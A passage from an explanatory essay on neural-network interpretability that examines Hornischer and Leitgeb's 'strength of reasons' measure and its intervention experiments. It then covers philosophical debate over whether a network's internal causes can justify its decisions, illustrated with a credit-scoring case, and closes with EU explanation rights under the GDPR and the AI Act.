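3. Multiply the probability of each case by e raised to the power of the unit's activation on it, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
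4. Compare the odds of the proposition before and after this update.

The formulas for the last two steps are

new probability of case k = e^(xₖ) · b(k) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ) · b(j)

strength = ½ · log(new odds / old odds)

where b(k) is the starting probability of case k, and the odds of a proposition are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.

In the example network, suppose cats and dogs are equally likely, so the old odds of "cat" are 1. For h1, the update multiplies the probability of each cat picture by e³ and of each dog picture by e¹. The new odds are e³/e¹ = e², so the strength for "cat" is half the log of e², which is 1. Because every cat produces the same activations, each unit's strength for "cat" is half the difference between its activation on cats and on dogs.

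| Unit | Activation on cats | Activation on dogs | Strength for "cat" | Probability of "cat" after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| h3 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 27% |

The ½ in the formula scales strength so that a unit whose activation is 1 whenever a proposition is true and −1 whenever it is false has a strength of 1. Hornischer and Leitgeb give the example of a neuron with a strength of 2.36 for the proposition that an image shows the digit 3. Updating on this neuron multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 112. If one image in ten shows a 3, the probability rises from 10% to about 93%.

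Strength has some advantages over class selectivity. It can be negative, and one vector gives a strength for every proposition about the cases, so the method can describe a polysemantic unit. It can also help to distinguish a unit that responds to ears from one that responds to sofas. Suppose h1 responds to sofas, with an activation of 3 when there is one and 1 when there isn't. If half of the cats and half of the dogs are on sofas, h1's strength is 1 for "sofa" and 0 for "cat". But if the cases include only cats on sofas and dogs on grass, its strength is 1 for both. The method takes little compute, because it only requires running the network on the chosen cases.

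A disadvantage is that the exponential gives unusually high activations a lot of influence. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on every dog, 0 on 99 cats and 10 on one other cat. The average of e raised to the activation is about 221 for the cats and 55 for the dogs, so the unit's strength for "cat" is about 0.7. The unit therefore counts as a reason for "cat" even though it is more active on dogs than on 99% of cats.

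### Experiments with handwritten digits

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a small convolutional network, which they trained to classify handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. For their cases, they used 1,024 labelled images held out from training and treated them as equally likely. Strengths were fairly low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. The output unit for each digit had a high strength for that digit, and the other output units had strongly negative ones. Any accurate classifier should show this pattern in its output units, so the hidden units are a better test.

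They intervened on the hidden layer just before the output, which has 128 units. In the first experiment, they took images of a digit d and changed the activations of the 20 units with the most negative strength for d. They replaced each unit's activation a on the image with m − 3a, where m was the unit's average activation. For every digit except 1, the network then predicted a different digit every time.

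In the second experiment, they took images of digits other than d, chose the 20 units with the highest strength for d, and set each to m − 5a. They then tested whether the network predicted d. It did so about 60% of the time for most digits, with 3, 4 and 9 as exceptions. This result is more informative than the first because any large enough disturbance may change a label, but one that changed it to a random other digit would produce d only about one time in nine. Neither experiment included a comparison with 20 randomly chosen units.

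Hornischer and Leitgeb also checked whether images that produce similar activations show the same digit, a property they call correctness. When they reduced the hidden layer's 128 activations to two dimensions, each digit formed its own cluster, which did not happen with the first convolutional layer. This means the digit can be decoded from the hidden layer, but the network may not use every unit that helps form the clusters.

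### How far the intervened activations are from normal

The value m − 3a differs from the unit's average by three times the activation it replaces, and m − 5a by five times. On a cat image, h1 is 3 and its average is 2, so the two formulas give −7 and −13, whereas h1 is normally 1 or 3. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where a dose of −1 gives h1 its activation on a dog, these are doses of −9 and −15. If a is close to zero, however, both formulas give roughly the unit's average, which is usually a much milder change. The paper does not report how far the interventions moved LeNet's units.

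The formulas can even push the label the wrong way. In the example network, h3 is the only unit with a negative strength for "cat". On a cat image, m − 3a sets it to 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, which raises D from 4 to 9 and makes "cat" more likely. If we instead measure h3 on a scale that is 3 lower, and the network adds the 3 back afterwards, its activation is −2 on cats and −1 on dogs, and its strength is still −0.5. But m − 3a is now −1.5 + 6 = 4.5, which lowers D to −9 and changes the label to "dog". The result depends on whether the original activation was positive or negative, and we can't tell which from the strength.

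LeNet's hidden units can produce negative values, which a non-linear function then replaces with zero. Hornischer and Leitgeb don't specify whether they intervened before or after this function, but their high success rates suggest that it was before. A unit with a negative strength for d will often be negative on images of d, and m − 3a then makes it strongly positive.

Large changes to activations are common in this field. Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiply features by up to 15. Some of these changes are harmless, as we saw, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. LeNet's hidden layer feeds directly into the digit scores, so there are no later layers where an intervention could activate a dormant pathway. But a unit whose outgoing weight is too small to matter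 on any real image can still change the label if its activation is large enough.

### A test on a language model

Hornischer and Leitgeb also looked for units related to sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using 1,024 sentences from film reviews as cases. A separate program scored the sentences, and they used the 25 most positive and the 25 most negative to calculate each unit's strength for positive and negative sentiment.

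They then asked the model to classify 500 other sentences, which it did with 91.2% accuracy. For sentences it had correctly classified as positive, they changed ten units in the last layer, setting the five with the highest strength for positivity to m − 5a and the five with the lowest to their averages. This changed the answer to "negative" in 97.9% of cases. The corresponding intervention for negative sentences, with m − 7a, changed the answer to "positive" in 98.6%.

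These rates are impressive for altering only ten of 896 units, but there were only two possible answers, so this test is closer to the easier of the digit experiments. The researchers also chose the units differently. To move LeNet away from a digit, they altered the units that counted against that digit, whereas here they mainly altered the units that counted in favour of the current answer. They don't explain this change, or why the multiplier was 3, 5 or 7.

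In a third test, the model wrote about the film *Titanic* while the researchers held the chosen units at multiples of their averages. To make the replies more negative, they set five units to 20 times their average. Across 100 attempts, the replies scored as more negative. But the sample reply in the paper is vague and rambling and hardly criticises the film, so the intervention may have partly damaged the model's ability to write.

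### Training for stronger reasons

If strengths measure how good a network's reasons are, training a network to increase them might improve it. Hornischer and Leitgeb added a term to the usual loss for the digit classifier:

extra loss = Σ_d e^(−s_d)

Here s_d is how strongly the output unit for digit d counts in favour of that digit. They trained a second network without the extra term, from the same starting weights and on the same images in the same order. The two were almost equally accurate, at 99.12% and 99.11%. In the harder intervention test, the network with the extra term reached 60% to 80% for every digit, while the other fell below 60% for six digits.

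The extra term also made the network more resistant to noise designed to increase its error, which the researchers added at several levels. At a noise level of 0.15, accuracy was 78.6% with the extra term and 69.9% without it. At 0.25, accuracy was 44.6% with the term and 27.1% without it.

Something other than better reasons may explain the gain in robustness. The term rewards a large gap between an output unit's values on its own digit and on other digits, and a large gap may be harder for noise to close. The attack also relies on gradients, which can become tiny when a network is very confident, so training may have weakened the attack more than it strengthened the network. A second version of the term rewards each output unit for being positive on its own digit and negative on the rest. It raised success in the harder intervention test to well above 90% for nine digits but did not make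 the network more robust, which makes the explanation through better reasons less likely still.

In the fairness experiment, they trained networks to predict whether people in Alabama earned more than $25,000 or $50,000 a year. They calculated the output unit's strength for the proposition that the network predicts a high income, once for men and once for women, and added the squared difference between the two to the loss. They repeated each comparison 100 times. At $25,000, the new term reduced this difference without reducing accuracy or changing two standard measures of fairness. At $50,000, the difference was already negligible without the term, but one of the standard measures improved with it.

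The first result mainly shows that training can reduce a quantity it penalises. The second is more interesting, but it is unclear why the term would help when it had almost nothing left to correct. Both extra losses also use only the strengths of output units, so the improvements provide little evidence about whether activations in hidden layers are reasons.

### Equal strengths, different effects

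The units h1 and h2 both have a strength of 1 for "cat", although only h1 affects the label. They get the same strength because the formula uses only activations, which depend on a unit's incoming weights but not its outgoing ones. If we changed h1's outgoing weight from 2 to −2, high activations would push the score towards "dog", yet h1 would still count as a reason for "cat". Something similar may happen in real networks, since Melander and colleagues found units in ViT-B that tracked a class but seemed to oppose it.

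Strengths can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose we double the weights and bias that feed into h1 and halve its outgoing weight. Its activations become 6 and 2, every score stays the same, and its strength for "cat" rises from 1 to 2.

Hornischer and Leitgeb require an interpretation to reflect how units interact, and point out that the weights and non-linear functions determine each unit's reasons vector from the vectors in the layer before. If we treat D as an output unit, its vector is 2·h1 − 2·h3 and its strength for "cat" is 3. This vector correctly excludes h2, but h2's own strength is still 1. One could correct for this by multiplying each strength by the unit's outgoing weight.

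| Unit | Strength for "cat" | Outgoing weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | | 3 |

The products add up to the strength of D. Each product is half of its unit's contribution to the difference between a cat's score and a dog's, so the correction turns strengths back into contributions. The correction would be harder in a real network, because units in deeper layers have no single outgoing weight, and the strengths no longer add up exactly when activations vary within a class.

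Hornischer and Leitgeb leave to future work whether the weights connect the vectors into a "network of reasons" that people could understand. Neither seems to have published a follow-up. Hornischer's *publications* still lists the paper as a preprint, and Leitgeb's *Curriculum Vitae and List of Publications* (2026) includes two forthcoming papers on the logic of reasons but none on the method for networks.

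Looking at groups of units doesn't remove the problem, because the method interprets a group by adding its units' vectors, again ignoring outgoing weights. The three hidden units together have a strength of 1.5 for "cat", and h2 contributes 1 of that. The two copies of h1 from the ablation example would have a combined strength of 2, although together they only have the same effect as the original unit.

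The interventions on groups are a better reply because they test effects on the label. The 60% success rate is good evidence that at least some of LeNet's 20 chosen units influence the label in the predicted direction. This may be because training adjusts a unit's activations and outgoing weights together, so units in the last hidden layer that are active on a digit tend to raise its score. But a group can succeed even if some of its units have no effect. For example, patching h1 and h2 together from a dog picture into a cat picture changes the label, but only because of h1. To find units like h2, the researchers would need to change the units in each group separately, or check whether ranking them by strength times outgoing weight works better. They would also need to test earlier layers, since they intervened only on the last layer before the output in both networks.

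Even a corrected strength would not explain a single decision. A unit has one strength for each proposition, calculated over all cases, so h1 is a reason of strength 1 for "cat" even when the input is a dog. A unit in SmartCredit could be a strong reason for "will repay" across thousands of applicants but be inactive for Lucie. Her bank would still have to trace what the unit did in her case.

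## Whether causes inside a network can justify its label

Suppose Lucie's bank traces how SmartCredit computed her score and finds that a unit tracking low income lowered it by 80 points. The bank has found a cause of the score, but philosophers disagree about whether such a cause can also be a reason for it, partly because "reason" has several meanings.

### Three kinds of reason

Cappelen and Dever borrow an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter betrayed him. John's motivating reason, the consideration he acts on, is the betrayal, which is a fact about Peter. John's knowledge of the betrayal is a fact about his own mind. It is an explanatory reason because it helps explain the punch, but it isn't what he punches Peter for. There may be no normative reason, one that counts in favour of the punch, because a betrayal doesn't necessarily make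 violence right.

Suppose h1 in the example network responds to sofas, no unit responds to ears, and the network labels a picture of a cat on a sofa "cat". The animal's pointed ears are a normative reason for the label, even though they had no effect on it. The fact that h1 was 3 is an explanatory reason. A classifier has no motives, so it has no motivating reasons in the ordinary sense. The closest equivalent is the presence of the sofa, because h1 responded to it.

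Müller (2025) says in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask why a bank refused them a credit card usually want a justification as well as a causal explanation, because they worry that the bank used the wrong criteria, such as ones that discriminate against foreigners. But whether the bank used such criteria is a question about what caused the refusal.

Müller thinks the people who use an AI system should be able to explain the decisions they base on it, but doesn't expect the system to explain its own reasoning. Three kinds of opacity can prevent people from explaining these decisions. In what Müller calls shallow opacity, the customer doesn't know how the system reached its output, but the bank knows or could find out. In standard opacity the experts don't know either, and in deep opacity they can't possibly find out. Making a bank disclose what it knows helps only with shallow opacity.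 Lucie's bank has already shown her everything, so her problem is harder.

### Reasons and content

Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is entitled to a reason that justifies her rejection, but they doubt that anyone will find one by looking inside SmartCredit. Their argument has three parts:

- Reasons have content, which means that they are about something, as the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is about the tower and the city. If 550 says nothing about Lucie, there is nothing to justify, and states without content couldn't justify it anyway.
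- Content depends on factors outside the network. For example, SmartCredit's output may be about credit because of its history, in which people trained it on credit cases. Philosophers call this view externalism about content.
- People have long justified their decisions without knowing anything about the networks of neurons in their own brains.

Cappelen and Dever conclude from the last point that we don't need to know a network's internal structure to explain or justify its decisions. They find it very tempting to conclude that this knowledge is also irrelevant, which would mean that studying the inside of a network could never lead to reasons.

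The step from "unnecessary" to "irrelevant" needs more argument. A doctor can often diagnose a broken leg without an X-ray, but an X-ray is still relevant to whether the leg is broken. Similarly, we can learn people's reasons without examining their brains, mainly by asking them. But if we doubt their answers, evidence about the brain can matter, for example when a judge's verdicts change after a stroke. SmartCredit outputs a number and can't answer questions, so the bank needs other evidence more than the judge's colleagues do.

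The inside of a network still matters if externalism about content is true. In the example network, the same training made both h1 and h2 track cats, so an externalist could say that both are about cats. But only h1 affects the label. Whether a state affects the label depends on facts inside the network, even if what the state means depends on facts outside it. If an externalist replies that content also depends on function, and that h2 has no function, then the inside of the network helps to determine content too.

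The claim that reasons need content is also controversial, as Cappelen and Dever acknowledge. Some philosophers think normative reasons are simply facts. On that view, the cat's ears count in favour of the label whether or not anything represents them. And the bank's refusal to give Lucie a mortgage needs a justification even if the output 550 has no content about her.

### Whether hidden layers have meanings

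Other critics think the hidden layers themselves are the problem. In Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Walid Saba takes up Browne and Swift's argument that explanation requires semantics, or meaning. Browne and Swift think researchers must either find a way to extract meanings from a network's hidden layers or concede defeat, and Saba recommends the second.

Browne and Swift hoped for explanations such as that a network labelled a picture "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. Saba objects that infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could produce 0.87. For example, if a neuron has two inputs with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, inputs of 1.5 and 0.4 give 0.75 + 0.12 = 0.87, and inputs of 0.6 and 1.9 give the same result (0.30 + 0.57). Saba argues that because one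 can't recover the inputs and weights from the activation, neither a neuron nor a group of neurons has a meaning that could explain anything.

But nobody has to recover the parts from the result, because the weights are fixed after training and anyone who runs the network can record what went into each unit. A result can also keep its meaning when information about its parts is lost. A calculator that displays 125 doesn't show whether someone added 58 and 67 or 60 and 65, but the display still means 125. Saba answers that symbolic programs keep a map of how they put their results together. A full list of a network's activations and weights is also such a map, although its parts have no names.

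The main difficulty is naming the parts, and the evidence on whether this can be done is mixed. Olah and colleagues could tell from a car detector's weights how it works, and Gao and colleagues used their account of a circuit to predict an error nobody had seen. But most neurons in the concept induction study had no confirmed name, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often disagree about the features. These results fall far short of a complete set of meanings, but they refute the claim that none can be extracted. Saba accepts that several units together usually represent a feature such as a cat's whiskers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no group of neurons has a meaning.

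### Trust based on a track record

If we can't find reasons inside a network, perhaps we don't need them. People trust thermometers without knowing how they work, because thermometers are usually right. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, contrasts two traditional views of justification. Internalists think a person has to be able to state the reasons for a belief. Externalists think a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can fully explain the process. (This is a view about justification, and is separate from externalism about content.)

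The philosopher Juan Durán, at first with Nico Formanek, applied the externalist view to computer systems and called the result computational reliabilism. Oh summarises three kinds of evidence that count under this view: the technical quality of the system, including its design and maintenance; its place in scientific practice, such as whether it implements established theories and how experts judge its results; and acceptance by scientific communities. SmartCredit might do well on technical quality but badly on scientific practice, because no established theory connects French film with unpaid mortgages.

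The most familiar evidence of reliability is accuracy on test cases. Let L be 1 when a classifier f gives the wrong label and 0 when it gives the right one. Then

expected error in use = E[L(f(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where x is an input, y is its true label and n is the number of test cases. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the estimate is sound if the test is large enough and the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. No one has to look inside the network. If a classifier were wrong once in 1,000 cases, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 test cases right in a row. A perfect score on 3,000 cases is therefore good evidence that it makes mistakes less often than that.

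The condition about the distribution often fails, as it did when Bench-Capon tested the welfare networks on a different mix of cases. Accuracy also depends on what counts as the right answer. Huang and Grote mention the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs, which costs may not measure well. SmartCredit has a similar problem because it learned to reproduce human assessors' scores. If the assessors were prejudiced, SmartCredit could match their scores perfectly and still predict repayment poorly.

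Cappelen and Dever raise a deeper objection. They imagine a network called StopSignDetector, which makes a light blink when a car's camera photographs a stop sign. They say its training shows only that most of the stop sign pictures share some structural property, S, which most of the other pictures lack. S may be too complicated to express in any human language. They see no reason to expect S to keep coinciding with stop signs in new pictures. A few pieces of coloured tape, or a change in the pixels too slight for people to notice, can separate the two.

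But success on new pictures is a reason to expect S to keep occurring with stop signs. If the detector is right about 3,000 new photographs from ordinary roads, it would be a remarkable coincidence if S had nothing to do with stop signs on those roads. Testers can then photograph signs at night, in the rain, or with tape on them. Further successes would make coincidence less likely, while any failures would show the conditions in which the detector shouldn't be trusted.

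Cappelen and Dever are right that testers can't cover every condition, and an attacker can search for the ones they missed. But reliability is always relative to conditions, so a detector can be reliable in normal traffic without being reliable against sabotage. Cappelen and Dever don't regard their objection as conclusive. They conjecture that a satisfactory theory of reliability would come close to being a theory of content.

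### When nobody has to trust the network

Sometimes scientists can use a network without having to justify its output. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they establish whether those ideas are correct.

In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were connected with their algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, which suggested that the connection was real. They then measured how sensitive the predictions were to each geometric property, and three stood out. This helped them form a conjecture, which they refined and proved by ordinary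 means. The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy or on anyone's understanding of how it works.

Lucie's bank has nothing like the proof, because it treats the score itself as grounds for refusing her. Duede thinks that this use of an output usually does require access to the network's logic, and that success on test data typically falls short of the standards of most scientific disciplines. The bank could move the score into the context of discovery by using it only to choose which applications an employee should examine closely. But the employee would then have to decide on independent grounds, and not just look for reasons to agree with the score.

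### Explanations in terms of beliefs and desires

Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that the bank could often explain a decision well enough without describing how the network works. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli uses "belief" and "desire" for whatever plays a similar role when we predict what a machine will do, and doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs and desires.

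Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough to assess whether a decision was justified, provided that it is brief and lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance. This is partly because we accept similar explanations from people. If a council bans tall buildings, a report that most members believed the ban would protect the area's parks is more useful than scans of their brains. Zerilli argues that if this is enough for a council, it should normally be enough for a machine that does a similar job.

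Suppose a system that assesses prisoners for parole "believes" that a prisoner over 21 whose offence was more serious than category 8 is high-risk. If its other beliefs concern past offences and behaviour in prison, we can predict that it will give a low score to a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence in category 7. Real systems can be this predictable. Zerilli cites a study in which researchers used only age and number of previous convictions to predict the results of a risk assessment tool that used 137 variables.

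An explanation of this kind can also show that a label is unjustified. Zerilli describes a network that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is enough to show that the reason is bad, because snow isn't a property of wolves. It allows someone who knows about wolves to judge the label, but doesn't justify the label itself.

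One difficulty is that two beliefs can predict the same labels. "It believes that cats have pointed ears" and "it believes that cats lie on sofas" fit the example network equally well until someone shows it a dog on a sofa. This test would settle the matter without anyone looking inside the network, as Zerilli could reply, but someone has to think of trying it. Finding a unit that responds to cushions and armrests would be a good reason to try.

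Zerilli accepts that we sometimes need deeper explanations, for example when a system malfunctions. In other cases we know the system's belief but find it puzzling. For example, a network might predict that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia. This makes sense once we learn that hospitals treat those patients more aggressively. The missing information is about hospitals, so even a perfect description of the network would not include it.

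### Justifying the decision instead of explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) go further and argue in *Justifiability and AI* that nobody needs to know the reasons behind an output. They think good explanations require motivating reasons, while justifications require only normative ones. In their view, we can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and we can give acceptable ethical reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms. For example, if a model decides who receives donated organs, the most important question is whether the resulting distribution is acceptable, and describing how the model computed it wouldn't answer that question.

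Babic and colleagues compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because they trust clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Babic and colleagues also compare this to an appeal court, which looks for legal errors in the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to discover the judge's true motives.

They use another example to argue that understanding is not sufficient for trust. In it, a simple, transparent algorithm allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

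The example shows that transparency doesn't guarantee trust but is still useful, because people would stop trusting the algorithm after discovering a good reason not to. If 1 patient in 100 drove a red sports car, only about 1 in 1,000 would lose a fair allocation because of the rule, so someone who looked only at the overall distribution of organs would probably miss it.

Similarly, the appeal court normally ignores the trial judge's motives, but if someone proves that the judge took a bribe, a well-written judgment is not enough to save the verdict. Babic and colleagues are right that we don't need to understand every process we trust. But new information about how a decision was made can undermine a justification that ignores the process.

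### How evidence from inside can defeat a justification

The best case for inspecting a network is that it can reveal evidence against relying on a label, even if no activation can justify a label by itself. SmartCredit's track record gives the bank a reason to believe its score for Lucie, but evidence from inside the network can take that reason away. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater.

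Suppose SmartCredit is right about 950 of the 1,000 people it rejects, or 95%. For 900 of them, the score depends mainly on income and missed payments, and SmartCredit is right about 891, or 99%. For the other 100, the score depends mainly on a feature for taste in film, and it is right about only 59. If the bank discovers that Lucie is one of the 100, the 95% figure, though still correct, is no longer a good reason to believe her score.

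The bank might discover this by changing Lucie's data and running SmartCredit again. But if the network infers her taste in film from thousands of its 100,000 inputs, changing one input at a time may have little effect. Changing the internal feature would be a more direct test, if the bank had identified it correctly. Internal evidence can also reveal problems that ordinary testing would miss, such as the hidden trigger that Barez and colleagues' probe could detect.

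How much a defeater matters depends on what the bank is trying to justify. Huang and Grote use "justification" for the decision to use a model on a whole population, and 95% accuracy may be enough to justify that. They note that Dishaw disagrees and thinks that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. Lucie could accept that the bank is justified in using SmartCredit but deny that it is justified in refusing her.

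Methods other than inspection can also find such problems. Huang and Grote mention arguments that explanations are best used as a sanity check, and that preparing the data better or detecting inputs unlike the training data is more efficient. Inspection can also suggest a defeater where there is none, because a network may hold information, such as Lucie's ethnicity, without using it.

Evidence from inside the network can also strengthen a justification, but only when combined with facts about the world. Suppose tests show that h1 responds to ears and not to sofas, and that the label depends on h1. This gives us a better reason to expect the right label for a dog on a sofa than perfect accuracy on the original pictures did. But ears are good evidence because of a fact about cats. A strong reasons vector would not be enough to justify the label, because h2 has one too.

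### What European law requires

Although philosophers disagree about what a reason is, the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In the case of the customer refused a phone contract, an administrative court in Vienna thought this information included the formula behind the customer's score, according to the Swiss banking law centre CDBF.

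In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely disclosing a formula, such as an algorithm, does not adequately explain a decision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that paragraph 59 treats a detailed description of every step the same way. According to the court's press release, the explanation must enable the person affected to understand and challenge the decision. A company that claims its method is a trade secret may have to disclose it to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

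Telling people how different data would have changed the result, as the court suggested, may not always enable them to challenge it. Huang and Grote point out that such explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation. For example, if Lucie's bank had recorded someone else's late payments as hers, telling her that a higher income would have reversed the decision wouldn't reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote propose letting people choose a limited number of changes to test.

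The court requires an explanation, but that doesn't mean the explanation has to contain good reasons. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) find no explicit requirement of justification in either the GDPR or the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act does refer to accountability, which they consider closely related to justification.

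Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It also applies when a human makes the final decision using the system's output. The wording does not require an account of individual units or weights.

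It is less clear when the right takes effect. The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems listed in the annex. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) adds that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026.

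On that reading, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Chapter III. If the delay includes those rules, the right may have little practical effect until December 2027. Lucie would have a stronger case under the GDPR, because no human was directly involved in her rejection.
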